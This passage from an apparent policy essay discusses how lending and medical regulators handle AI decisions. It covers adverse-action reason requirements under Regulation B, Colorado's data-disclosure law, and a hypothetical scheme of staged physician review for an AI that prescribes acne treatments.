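Under Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity, American lenders already have to give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau states in its official interpretation that a lender must disclose the principal reasons but need not give any particular number of them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains how specific they have to be. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, but it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had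 lived at their address too briefly.

Such a notice tells an applicant which fact to check, but its value depends on whether the stated reason is the real one. In a September 2023 circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not pick reasons from its sample form if those reasons are inaccurate. The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with an earlier one on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Regulation B still requires specific reasons, but lenders no longer have that guidance on how it applies to models whose reasons are hard to identify.

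In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Even if a lender accurately gives "rental history" as its reason for denying credit, the applicant cannot tell whether the model uses rental history as a substitute for race. Someone would have to compare many applications to find out.

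A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 deals more directly with the problem of wrong data. Banks will have to disclose that they use AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A customer could then find someone else's debt in her file even if nobody could explain the model. The state has also adopted rules that cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). None of these laws requires the bank to look for a readable model first, as Rudin's rule would have.

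### Checking the answers instead of the model

A regulator could also allow AI in high-stakes work on the condition that people check its decisions. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of mild topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions after the prescriptions are issued, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

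This is close to what London recommends, since the system is given more freedom if it performs well. But a few hundred cases provide little evidence about rare mistakes. If one prescription in 500 were dangerous, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no dangerous prescriptions in the first 100, and a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 500. The short list of mild treatments probably protects patients from rare mistakes more than the reviews do.

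The reviews can work without an interpretable model because a physician can look at the patient's skin and medical history and decide independently whether the prescription is right. A judge can only check a recidivism score by examining the reasons for it, because nobody can tell at the hearing whether the defendant will be arrested in the next two years. If he stays in prison, nobody will ever find out what he would have done.
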